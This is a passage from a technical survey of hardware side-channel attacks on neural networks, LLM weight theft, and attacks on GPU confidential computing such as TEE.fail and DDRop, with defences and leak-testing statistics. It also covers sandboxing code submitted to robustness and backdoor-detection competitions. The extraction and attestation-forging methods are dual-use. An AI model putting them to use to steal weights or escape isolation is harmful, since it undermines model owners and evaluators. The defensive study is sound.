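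Attackers predict energy use by counting bits. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that change when one replaces the other. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of its bits that are 1. If a register starts at zero, the Hamming distance to its new value equals the new value's Hamming weight.

### Testing guesses by correlation

Correlation analysis compares these predictions with measurements:

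1. Send the device a known input and record its emissions.
2. Guess the secret weight.
3. Calculate the intermediate value that the device would produce if the guess were right.
4. Predict the emission by counting the bits that would change.
5. Repeat for many inputs and calculate how closely the predictions follow the measurements.

The attacker does this for every candidate weight and keeps the one with the highest correlation.

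Suppose the device multiplies a secret weight by an input and writes the product to a register that held zero. The attacker wants to know whether the weight is 3 or 5. The measurements below are invented and use arbitrary units.

| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Bits changed | Product if the weight is 5 | Bits changed | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (binary 11) | 2 | 5 (binary 101) | 2 | 12 |
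| 3 | 9 (binary 1001) | 2 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 25 (binary 11001) | 3 | 19 |
| 7 | 21 (binary 10101) | 3 | 35 (binary 100011) | 3 | 16 |

With predictions $p_i$, measurements $m_i$ and averages $\bar p$ and $\bar m$, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2\;\sum_i(m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

The correlation is 0.99 for a weight of 3 and −0.11 for a weight of 5, so the attacker chooses 3. They don't need to know how much energy one bit takes, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the measurements.

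A weight of 6 would fit as well as 3, since doubling a binary number shifts its bits without changing how many are 1. Attackers can usually tell the two apart once the device adds the product to a nonzero running total. Real measurements are also far noisier than these. One weight's effect is tiny compared with that of everything else the chip is doing, so attackers need thousands or millions of recordings.

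### BarraCUDA

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) applied correlation analysis to the GPUs in two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Companies use such hardware to run neural networks inside products like cameras and drones.

The attack relies on the way a GPU applies a filter to an image. The GPU can't do all the multiplications at once, so it builds up the result as a series of partial sums:

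$$s_j=s_{j-1}+w_jx_j$$

An attacker who has already recovered the earlier weights can calculate $s_{j-1}$, which leaves only $w_j$ to guess. Horvath and colleagues tried about 35,000 candidates for each 16-bit weight. At that rate, a filter with nine weights takes about 320,000 guesses, compared with about $10^{41}$ if the attacker had to guess all nine together. The attacker can use the same recordings for every weight. However, Mohammadi and colleagues warn that an early mistake distorts later results.

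The attacker has physical access to the device, removes its heatsink, cools the chip with a fan and places a probe beside it. They know the network's architecture and own an identical device, on which they can load weights of their choice to find out when each one leaks. Knowing the inputs is enough for 16-bit weights, but the attacker may have to choose the inputs for 8-bit weights, because one instruction can combine four weights. Setting three of the four inputs to zero isolates the remaining weight.

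The target was EfficientNet-B0, a published image classifier, with random numbers as its weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Layers recovered | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most measurements needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
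| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

At those rates, calculating all the listed parameters in sequence would take about 40 days for the Jetson Nano and 26 hours for the Orin Nano, though an attacker could split the work across several machines. Horvath and colleagues stopped at the first layer on the Orin Nano because later layers combine four weights at a time, which gives about 4.3 billion candidates.

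The paper measures errors by the rank of the true weight among the candidates. The true weight reaches first place for individual weights, but the paper gives no error rate for the whole set. One passage describes recovering a single filter from the first two layers, which is hard to reconcile with 9,564 parameters. The results are good evidence that GPU weights leak, but they don't establish how accurate a complete stolen model would be.

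A follow-up, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits that do most of the multiplication in large networks. It predicted the combined energy of all the parallel calculations that use the same weight, instead of just one, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. The paper gives the average number of measurements as 100,000 in one place and 300,000 in another, and contrasts this with the millions that BarraCUDA needed. But BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano was 300,000, so the reduction may be smaller than this suggests, although the newer attack faced a faster clock and more parallel work. Combining data from several moments that involve the same weight helped further, and in one case identified the weight after 10,000 measurements.

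### A magnetic sensor on the power cable

Recovering an architecture is much easier. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable and recorded a single query. They didn't open the GPU, and they needed to know the input's size but not its contents. The query had to contain a batch of images, typically 64 to 96 for networks that classify ordinary photographs, to keep enough of the GPU busy.

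A GPU finishes one step of a network, such as a convolution, before it starts the next. Its power draw drops sharply between steps, so an attacker can use a recording of it to tell the steps apart. Maia and colleagues trained one neural network to recognize the type of each step and others to estimate its size. They then adjusted the estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input. The method reconstructed networks as deep as ResNet101, although it works best when the attacker trains on the same GPU model as the target uses.

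The signal in the cable depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not noticeably on the data's values, so this attack cannot recover weights. It can supply the architecture that BarraCUDA assumes the attacker already has. Maia and colleagues also used the recovered architectures to build surrogate models for transfer attacks.

### Language models

In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues list power and electromagnetic attacks on ordinary processors, GPUs, custom accelerators and FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits). They report that one attack, NNLeak, extracted complete networks from an accelerator. Most of the targets were convolutional image classifiers, and they describe transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, as largely unexplored. Two papers from 2026 begin to explore transformers.

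In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) made side-channel recordings of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, while it ran a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They tried to recover the generated text rather than the weights, which are public. A classifier trained on about 1,700 recordings of each of 50 words identified the word being generated 97.2% of the time.

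They also estimated the model's hidden vector from the emissions and multiplied it by the public output matrix to score every token. For words in the training recordings, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For new words, it ranked in the top 100 of 128,256 tokens in 67% of recordings but never in the top five. These rankings for new words are enough to suggest a topic, but usually not to read the text.

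Another model reconstructed the user's prompt from the hidden vector and recovered its keyword in 88.7% of tests. Every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one other word, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversation. The experiment also fixed the processor's speed and used an electrical trigger to mark the start of each calculation, and a real attacker couldn't count on either.

The other experiment, from *Kraken*, used an antenna instead of a probe. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues ran the same size of Llama model on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and recorded its electromagnetic emissions from a metre away through glass. They assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a group, and tried to identify the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After 2 million recordings, the true weight ranked first, fifth and twelfth in three tests. *Kraken* calls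 this a proof of concept that is not yet practical to exploit.

### Masking, shuffling and noise

Masking splits each secret number into random shares. If the arithmetic wraps round at 256, a weight of 3 might become 10 and 249 in one run, then 200 and 59 in the next. Neither share alone reveals anything about the weight. The device multiplies each share by the input and adds the results to get the correct answer. Activation functions and other non-linear steps need special circuits, because the device can't process each share separately.

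These circuits need more time, area or energy than unmasked ones. *MaskedNet* (2019), which partly masked a network with binary weights, increased the running time from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles. *BoMaNet* (2020) masked a whole network on an FPGA with only 3.5% more delay but an area overhead of 5.9 times. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) describes another masked design with an energy overhead of 5.5 times.

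Masking with two shares doesn't stop an attacker who combines the signals from both. In *MaskedNet*'s tests, such an attack succeeded with well under 40,000 measurements. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) describes a later design that passed tests with up to 1 million measurements, but only against attacks that don't combine shares. More shares give more protection, though *Double Strike* (2026) notes that the overhead grows quadratically.

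Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications. If a filter has nine weights, a given moment in the recording matches the multiplication the attacker is targeting only about one time in nine. The correlation falls to roughly a ninth, and the attacker needs about 81 times as many measurements, because that number grows with the inverse square of the correlation. The attacker can reduce the number by adding up the signal over all nine moments. Shuffling takes extra time and power, and it doesn't hide how long an activation function takes. Random delays can help hide this, and they added 2.8% to 11% overhead in a test on a layer with 4,096 neurons.

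Added noise makes each measurement less informative, but the attacker can average it out. If the noise doubles, the attacker needs about four times as many measurements, while the device uses extra power all the time. Metal shielding uses no extra power and, according to *Kraken*, would stop the leak to a distant antenna, but it does much less against an attacker who can open the case.

For filters, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues suggest starting each running total at the filter's secret bias instead of zero. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, but they don't test this. Alhalawani and colleagues also propose shielding, shuffling and masking for language models without testing them. Mohammadi and colleagues' comparison of defences describes most overheads only as increases in delay, power or chip area, so a designer can't use it to work out which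 defence gives the most protection for the money.

### Devices in the attacker's hands and guarded data centres

BarraCUDA assumes an attacker who can open a device and measure it for weeks, as anyone who buys a smart camera can. Evaluators should therefore not assume that the weights in such a product will stay secret. Encrypting the memory, as a trusted execution environment does, doesn't by itself remove the signal, because the processor still has to compute with the decrypted weights. It is less clear how much a partial theft would help an attacker, because BarraCUDA didn't test whether knowing the first two layers makes adversarial examples easier to find.

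In a guarded data centre, an outsider can't remove a heatsink or place a probe. A large GPU also spreads its calculations over many more processing blocks than a Jetson, and BarraCUDA suggests that an attacker might need several probes at once. Processing requests in batches gives limited protection. On the Orin Nano, a batch of 16 images raised the number of measurements needed from about 300,000 to 500,000.

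The architecture is more exposed than the weights. *Energon* (2025) recorded the power draw of an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, and found distinct patterns for transformers with different numbers of layers and attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer). Guards at the door may not prevent such measurements. Méndez Real and Salvador describe attacks that read a machine's built-in power sensors through software, which could let a tenant sharing the machine take these measurements remotely. An employee could also attach a sensor like Maia and colleagues' to a cable, which is far easier than probing an open chip.

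None of these experiments recovered a complete layer of a large language model, and none measured a live commercial service. Correlation analysis depends on known inputs, but a commercial service combines requests from many customers, whose inputs the attacker doesn't know. At BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes per weight, the calculations for a model with 1 billion weights would take more than 11,000 years on one machine, or more than a year on 10,000 machines.

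## Testing for leaks and isolating the model

The attacks described so far show what leaked from particular machines, but an evaluator who hosts a model needs to know whether their own machine leaks. The basic test is to change one secret, keep everything else the same, and check whether the signal changes.

### Comparing two secrets

Suppose a chatbot runs with secret system prompt A in half of the runs and secret system prompt B in the other half. Meanwhile, a test program on the same machine plays the part of a co-located tenant and times its own memory reads. These figures are invented:

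| | Runs | Mean read time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1,000 | 150.0 ns | 8 ns |
| Prompt B | 1,000 | 151.5 ns | 10 ns |

Welch's t-test divides the difference between the means by the typical size of a difference due to chance:

$$t=\frac{\bar x_A-\bar x_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\dfrac{s_B^2}{n_B}}}$$

Here $\bar x$ is a mean, $s$ a standard deviation and $n$ a number of runs. The example gives $t=-3.7$. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's version doesn't assume that both groups vary equally, which suits leak testing because a secret can change the spread of a signal as well as its average. To find how often chance would produce such a value, the evaluator also needs the degrees of freedom:

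$$\nu=\frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1}+\dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

In the example $\nu$ is about 1,900, so large that $t$ follows the normal distribution almost exactly.

Hardware testers commonly report a leak when $|t|$ exceeds 4.5, which happens by chance about seven times in a million. The threshold is strict because a power recording may contain thousands of moments, and the tester runs a separate t-test on each. Testing 10,000 moments at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 500 false alarms on a device with no leak.

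The value of −3.7 doesn't reach the threshold. With 4,000 runs per prompt and the same means and spreads, $t$ would be −7.4, which would count as a leak even though the machine had not changed.

The evaluator should run A and B in random order, since a machine that warms up during the test could otherwise seem to leak. State left over from earlier runs can also distort results. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared a GPU's speed with its security mode on and off. An early run showed a 16% slowdown instead of the true 2% because previous programs had left the GPU in an abnormal state. They restarted the machine between runs to prevent this.

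### Separating individual runs

A large $t$ doesn't mean an attacker can use the leak. If the read times in the example are normally distributed, an attacker who sees one run and picks the prompt with the nearer mean is right only 53% of the time. Averaging 100 runs with the same prompt raises this to about 80%.

Evaluators therefore also train a classifier to guess the secret from the recorded signal and score it on runs that it has not seen. If the two secrets are equally common and the classifier gets a share $a$ of $n$ independent held-out runs right, its distance from chance in standard errors is

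$$z=\frac{a-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

An accuracy of 60% on 400 runs gives $z=4$, which is strong evidence of a leak. With more than two secrets, chance accuracy is lower. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the GH200's shared counters to tell ten GPU programs apart with 94% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

The held-out runs should come from separate sessions and, if possible, from another machine. Otherwise the classifier may learn to recognize the session instead of the secret.

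### Why a failed test doesn't rule out a leak

A test can miss a leak because it has too few measurements. The evaluator should therefore report how large a leak the data still allow. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the means runs from 0.7 to 2.3 nanoseconds, which is more informative than "no leak detected".

The t-test also compares only averages. If reads with prompt A take 140 or 160 nanoseconds equally often, and reads with prompt B always take 150, the means are equal but a single read reveals the prompt. A classifier would find this leak easily, but it might miss a pattern that a different classifier, or the same one with more data, would find. Masked hardware can likewise leak and still pass a test that examines each share separately.

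Other secrets may leak even if A and B look identical. Mohammadi and colleagues note that leakage from a neural network is harder to detect than leakage of a short cryptographic key because it can differ greatly between layers and depend on the architecture and the input. A test of one layer with two inputs is therefore weak evidence about other layers or inputs.

The measuring tool can also cause errors. NVIDIA's security mode restricts fine-grained GPU timers to limit timing leaks and turns off much of the profiling software. Asad and Grunseid found that the standard timer could return negative durations. They used a different GPU clock, and an attacker might be able to do the same. Evaluators can check their equipment by adding a small artificial leak, such as an extra delay with prompt B, and confirming that the test finds it.

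### How much a channel can carry

For a covert channel, the evaluator can calculate how fast information could escape. Suppose a sender transmits $R$ bits per second, and each bit arrives wrong with probability $p$, whether it was a 0 or a 1. This is a binary symmetric channel. If the errors are independent, its capacity, the highest rate at which error correction can still make the message reliable, is

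$$C=R\,(1-H(p)),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H(p)$ is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about each bit. It is 0 if no bits are wrong and 1 if half are wrong, because the receiver could then do as well by tossing a coin.

The counter channel between GPU partitions carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. $H(0.015)$ is about 0.112, so the capacity is about 7,500 bits per second. This is less than the almost 8,400 correct bits received per second because the receiver can't identify the wrong ones. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also ran a version with two sets of counters, at 15,500 bits per second with about 5% errors. Its capacity is higher, at about 11,000 bits per second, despite the higher error rate.

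| What the sender transmits | Size | Time at 7,500 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 20 known architectures the model has | 5 bits | Under a thousandth of a second |
| True labels of 10,000 test images in ten categories | 33,000 bits | 4 seconds |
| 1,000 test questions of 200 characters each | 1.6 million bits | 3.5 minutes |
| 7 billion eight-bit weights | 56 billion bits | 86 days |

These times assume a cooperating sender, a program that already has the secret and deliberately encodes it in its memory accesses. Such a sender might be a malicious component hidden in the serving software. An ordinary chatbot doesn't encode its weights this way, so the 86 days are not an estimate of how long it would take to spy on one. Attackers on the same hardware recovered no weights without such a sender.

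### Separate machines, partitions and clean memory

A dedicated server stops other tenants from watching the model through shared processors, memory or GPUs. The whole server must be dedicated, because separate GPUs in one server can still leak information through a shared memory controller. A dedicated server also keeps out attackers who would take over the machine from within. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) describes how an ordinary program on some Nvidia workstation cards gained full control of the host despite error-correcting memory.

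The cost of a dedicated server is mostly unused capacity. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that large language models usually fill whole servers anyway, so their owners may pay little extra. But Jain and colleagues also describe attackers who reach a dedicated server over the data centre's management network, or from another tenant's GPU on the same high-speed links. The model's owner must also trust the provider's staff, and the timing of replies still leaks information unless the server separates its users' prefix caches.

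GPU partitions are cheaper but provide weaker isolation. The owner has to trust both NVIDIA's hardware and the driver that all the partitions share. Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested the shared counters and found that partitioning did not protect them. With partitioning on or off, a second program had to access about 360 to 380 regions to displace the first program's counter. NVIDIA has another form of sharing that gives each tenant a separate driver, but it doesn't support machines with Arm processors, such as the GH200.

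Clearing memory between programs removes the kind of leftover data that LeftoverLocals read. The owner must trust the driver or firmware to do the clearing, and clearing does not affect contention while programs run. It may also miss reuse within a single program. Jain and colleagues note that PyTorch, the software beneath many language-model servers, keeps blocks of GPU memory for a long time and may reuse them for different requests or users. The GPU treats all of this as one program, so clearing memory when the program ends comes too late.

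### Confidential computing on GPUs

A cloud provider normally controls the hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, and can use it to read the machines' memory. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent this, an approach the industry calls "confidential computing". Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor doesn't have. Intel's older SGX protects a smaller area of memory, called an enclave.

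The owner also needs to know that the remote machine has this protection before sending it the weights. In remote attestation, the processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that only genuine hardware should have. The owner checks the signature and then releases the key that decrypts the weights.

NVIDIA has extended the scheme to GPUs. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a signing key built into each GPU and an attestation service that checks the GPU and the processor together. On NVIDIA's Blackwell servers, up to eight GPUs can work as one protected group connected by encrypted links. Jain and colleagues add that this encryption doesn't cover the ordinary network between racks, and that a single machine without the feature breaks the protection of a larger system.

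Sources disagree about whether weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they are, while Jain and colleagues explain that the GPU stores them unencrypted and only restricts access, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The second account is more convincing because it gives a reason, and Asad and Grunseid say they didn't audit security. If Jain and colleagues are right, someone who can probe the GPU's memory chips could read the weights directly.

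Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs:

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Large language model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Large language model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| Serving with unpatched or unsuitable settings | 30% to 40% |

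Encryption makes each command from the processor to the GPU take at least 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that imitated a language model, generating one token took 181 commands. With protection on, the program ran 2.4 times slower when it sent the commands separately, but 4% slower when it recorded them once and replayed them as a group. Jain and colleagues quote slowdowns of 10% to 20% from earlier studies, so a provider shouldn't assume a 3% slowdown without measuring its own software.

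### Physical attacks on protected memory

Confidential computing assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains that the cloud company usually both guards the machine and runs the hypervisor, and that the design requires trusting the company only with the first role. Since 2025, researchers have shown how cheaply somebody with access to the machine can defeat the protection.

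*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The board cost under $1,000 to build, compared with the roughly $170,000 quoted in earlier work. It only reads encrypted traffic on DDR5, the current type of server memory. That is enough because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who learns the ciphertexts of a few known values can recognize those values when the processor reads them again. By observing one signing operation, the researchers recovered an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date.

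With that key they could sign false attestations for any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running a language-model application without any protection, by presenting another machine's GPU attestation as their own. An owner of model weights who relied on the check would have sent the decryption key to an ordinary computer.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, to this deterministic encryption. Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same memory location, but SecurityWeek notes that it works only on the older DDR4. Intel's earlier consumer version of SGX resisted such attacks by varying the encryption on every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

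*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) went further with an interposer whose parts cost $159. It makes the memory discard selected writes without alerting the processor, so the old contents stay in place. They still decrypt correctly because the hardware doesn't check whether they are current. The attacker also needs control of the hypervisor, but the design already assumes the attacker has it.

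On Intel TDX, the researchers discarded the writes that were supposed to empty a new page table, which tells a virtual machine what memory it may use. The table kept contents they had prepared, which gave their own virtual machine access to any address. They then switched a victim's machine into debug mode and copied its memory in readable form. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success because they could only overwrite the debug setting with effectively random bits. They also made a virtual machine of their own pass attestation as a trusted one. An optional, stronger TDX mode blocks the attack on the victim but not the false attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first interposer attack to alter data on an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading it.

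### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD published advisories on TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue a fix. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors through an update. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies accept the DDRop findings but consider that attack outside their threat models because it needs physical access. The article describes the effect on AMD's system as more limited.

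*AMD SEV-SNP* argues that these attacks confirm the decision to leave physical attackers out of the threat model. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help customers who bought the protection so that they wouldn't have to trust the provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician, a supplier or a law-enforcement agency could arrange the one brief visit needed to install the device. The same assumption appears in systems built on such hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), which attests properties of large models on TDX and NVIDIA's H100, trusts both components and excludes physical attacks.

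Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. Both measures make the attacks harder, but they again require trusting the people who guard the building.

### Attacks through software and the network

Some recent attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one from ETH Zurich, disclosed in April 2026. The provider's start-up firmware, which AMD's design doesn't trust, skips two commands that should lock the processor's internal memory routing. The attacker can then discard the writes that set up SEV-SNP's access-control table, while the processor reports no problem. The researchers could read and change protected memory every time. AMD treated this as a vulnerability and listed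 firmware updates, in contrast to its response to DDRop.

Updating a chip's firmware doesn't always restore trust in it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that an attacker who runs code in outdated firmware on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors can extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Because the secret is tied to the chip, the owner can no longer rely on the chip's attestation that it is running newer firmware.

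Attestation also identifies the software a machine runs but not its location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker silently redirects a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection.

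### Splitting a model between an enclave and a GPU

The GPU in a phone or personal computer often has no protected mode, and running a whole language model in an enclave is slow. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) keeps the sensitive parts of the model in an SGX enclave and sends other work to an ordinary GPU, using random numbers to disguise the values that pass between them. A four-layer test model produced 8.4 tokens per second this way, compared with 1.8 in the enclave alone and 17.4 on the GPU alone.

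The description of SecureInfer is inconsistent about the most important choice, which is where to run the matrix multiplication. In the abstract, most of it runs on the GPU, but in a table, the main matrix layers are in the enclave. The security test is also weak evidence for the enclave. Nayan and colleagues trained copies on the model's answers, and the copies were much worse with the defences on, but those defences included random changes to the answers. An attacker who only sends queries sees the same answers wherever the calculation happens, so the random changes probably explain the result. SecureInfer also assumes that nobody can break into the enclave, which is a strong assumption when the attacker owns the device.

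### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

CloakLM tries to make stolen data hard to use. Its designers consider attackers who can copy raw bytes from the GPU's memory, or from the link between the processor and the GPU, but can't see the serving software's own records. Normally these attackers don't need the records, because the software stores the weights in order in large continuous blocks. CloakLM makes three changes:

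1. It fills the idle capacity of the link with meaningless traffic, which slows down anybody copying data over it.
2. It loads the model's layers in random order.
3. It scatters the weights among two-megabyte pages of memory, and can move them again later.

The serving software keeps a map of the new positions, so the model gives the same answers as before.

Jain and colleagues tested the scattering with an attacker who knew the architecture and one correct output. The attacker tried different arrangements of the copied blocks until the model produced that output. Without CloakLM, the attacker rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the attacker couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time, because the 32 pages holding that data can be ordered in about $10^{35}$ ways.

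The evidence on the link is weaker. Jain and colleagues simulated the wiretap in software and targeted a small image classifier with two categories. Loading the classifier's layers in random order reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than chance. The extra traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes, which is still short for a model that stays in memory for weeks.

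CloakLM didn't measurably slow text generation. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion, and scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU.

The page order is a reasonable secret by Kerckhoffs's principle because the software can replace it at any time. But the attacker in the tests searched for that order almost blindly. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker might match each stolen page to the most similar page of the original and recover the order without guessing. Jain and colleagues, who describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", didn't test this kind of adaptive attack.

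Unlike confidential computing, CloakLM also trusts the hypervisor and the rest of the host's software. Its designers present the two as complementary. An owner who uses both gets some protection for the unencrypted GPU memory, but a provider that defeats the confidential virtual machine can also read CloakLM's map.

| Method | What it closes | Whom the owner must trust | Measured slowdown | What remains open |
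|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated server | Contention with other tenants | The provider and its staff | Not measured | Reply timing, power, network and physical access |
| GPU partitions | Direct access to another tenant's share of the GPU | The provider, and NVIDIA's hardware and driver | Not measured | Shared counters and driver |
| Memory clearing | Data left by finished programs | The driver or firmware | Not measured | Contention, and reuse within one program |
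| Confidential computing | Reading by the provider's software and on encrypted links | The chip makers and whoever guards the machine | About 1% to 3% for well-configured serving | Physical attacks, timing, power, flaws in firmware and attestation |
| CloakLM | Easy reconstruction from raw copies of the weights | The host's software, drivers and firmware | None measurable after loading | Control of the host, adaptive attacks, timing, power |

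### Matching the isolation to the attacker

An evaluator who owns the server and controls access to the building can exclude most of these attackers with a dedicated machine. If a cloud company owns the server, confidential computing adds protection against the company's software and remote administrators with little overhead, but the evaluator should state in the threat model that anyone with physical access to the hardware is trusted.

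That assumption fails for the encrypted classifier that runs on the attacker's own machine. The owner has plenty of time to install an interposer, and the vendors don't claim to prevent this. The evaluator should also measure the classifier's robust accuracy against a white-box attacker, because someone may be able to obtain its weights for a few hundred dollars.

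## Isolating attacks, models and test data during an evaluation

An evaluator who has secured the machine still has to run other people's programs on it. In a public robustness competition, some teams submit attacks and others submit defended models. Any of these programs might read the true labels, copy the test images or tamper with the scorer. The evaluator has to control what each program can access while it runs and what its authors receive afterwards.

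*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest of this kind held for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules for the next year's successor, which let attacks query the models.

The organisers of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, also had to run outsiders' code on secret data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that teams submitted programs to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and later triggers with a particular input. TrojAI's scores therefore don't measure robustness to adversarial examples.

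### From upload to published score

When a team submits a program that attacks the small-photograph classifier, something must stay hidden at each step from submission to the published score.

| Step | What must stay hidden | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The attack program | Defenders and rival attackers, at least until the round ends |
| Container | Other submissions, the evaluator's systems and the internet | The attack program |
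| Query gateway | Weights, gradients and any output the threat model excludes | The attack program |
| Query gateway | Which image is the unaltered original | The model under attack |
| Scorer | True labels | The attack program and the model |
| Log | Test images and labels | Every team, including the one that submitted the program |
| Released result | Anything that reveals individual test labels | Every team and the public |

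The team first packs the program and its libraries into a container, which runs the same way on any suitable machine. TrojAI's teams shared their containers through Google Drive, and a server at NIST checked for new files about every ten minutes. The server opened every connection because policy ruled out incoming ones. NIST didn't vet the programs, so each team had to name a contact at its institution in case its program did something unusual. The secrecy can be temporary, as in the 2018 challenge, which required teams to publish their code before the final round.

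The container has to run without internet access so that the program can't send out the test images or fetch answers. A container shares its host's kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw there could let the program escape. Running the container inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, adds a second barrier. The 2017 competition and TrojAI did this.

TrojAI gave each virtual machine its own processor cores, memory, disk and GPU, and disconnected it from the internet during a run. Reese and colleagues consider the machines completely isolated except for some shared bandwidth. But Song and colleagues' timing channel worked between separate GPUs that used the same server's main memory. An evaluator should therefore test a claim of isolation before relying on it.

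A team may enter both an attack and a defence, as the 2017 winners did. If the two ran side by side, the defence could pass its gradients to the attack through a covert channel. In 2017, each virtual machine ran only one program on one batch of images at a time. The 2018 design gave each model-attack pair its own subnetwork, where the two could communicate only through a very limited web interface.

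That interface, the query gateway, passes the attack's images to the model and returns only what the threat model allows, which in 2018 was the final decision. It also counts the queries and returns an error once the attack has used its 1,000 for a test image.

The gateway is also meant to stop the model from using earlier inputs to appear robust. An attack usually sends many altered versions of one photograph, and a model that remembered the original could give every near-copy the same label. The 2018 rules therefore required models to treat each image independently of earlier inputs, and the organisers checked that they did.

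An attack doesn't need the true labels used for scoring. In the 2017 competition, each attack received the images, the perturbation budget and, if it was targeted, the wrong label it had to produce. The organisers then moved any colour value that exceeded the budget to the nearest permitted value before passing the image to a defence.

The scorer also needs a rule for crashes, since an attacker might find it easier to crash a model than to fool it. In 2017 the organisers scored attacks only against defences that had processed every image, so causing a crash earned nothing and the score measured classification alone. In 2018 any legitimate image that a model failed to classify counted as an adversarial example, which fits a threat model in which the attacker only wants the classifier to stop working.

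Logs help a team find out why its program failed, but a program can copy any data it reads into its log. TrojAI shared logs only with the team that had submitted the program, which keeps rivals from reading them but still lets that team use them to obtain test data. TrojAI also had a separate debugging server that used a few examples from the public training data. A cautious evaluator could return full logs from a server like that and only a short error code from the run on secret test data.

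### What a series of scores gives away

The published score leaks a little information about the test labels. A defender can submit a classifier, change its answer for one image and submit it again. If the score rises, the new answer is right.

Suppose a secret test has $n$ images in $k$ equally common categories, and the leaderboard shows how many the classifier got right. Each score has $n+1$ possible values and so reveals at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. The labels contain $n\log_2 k$ bits, so the number of submissions needed to recover them all is at least

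$$\frac{n\log_2 k}{\log_2(n+1)}$$

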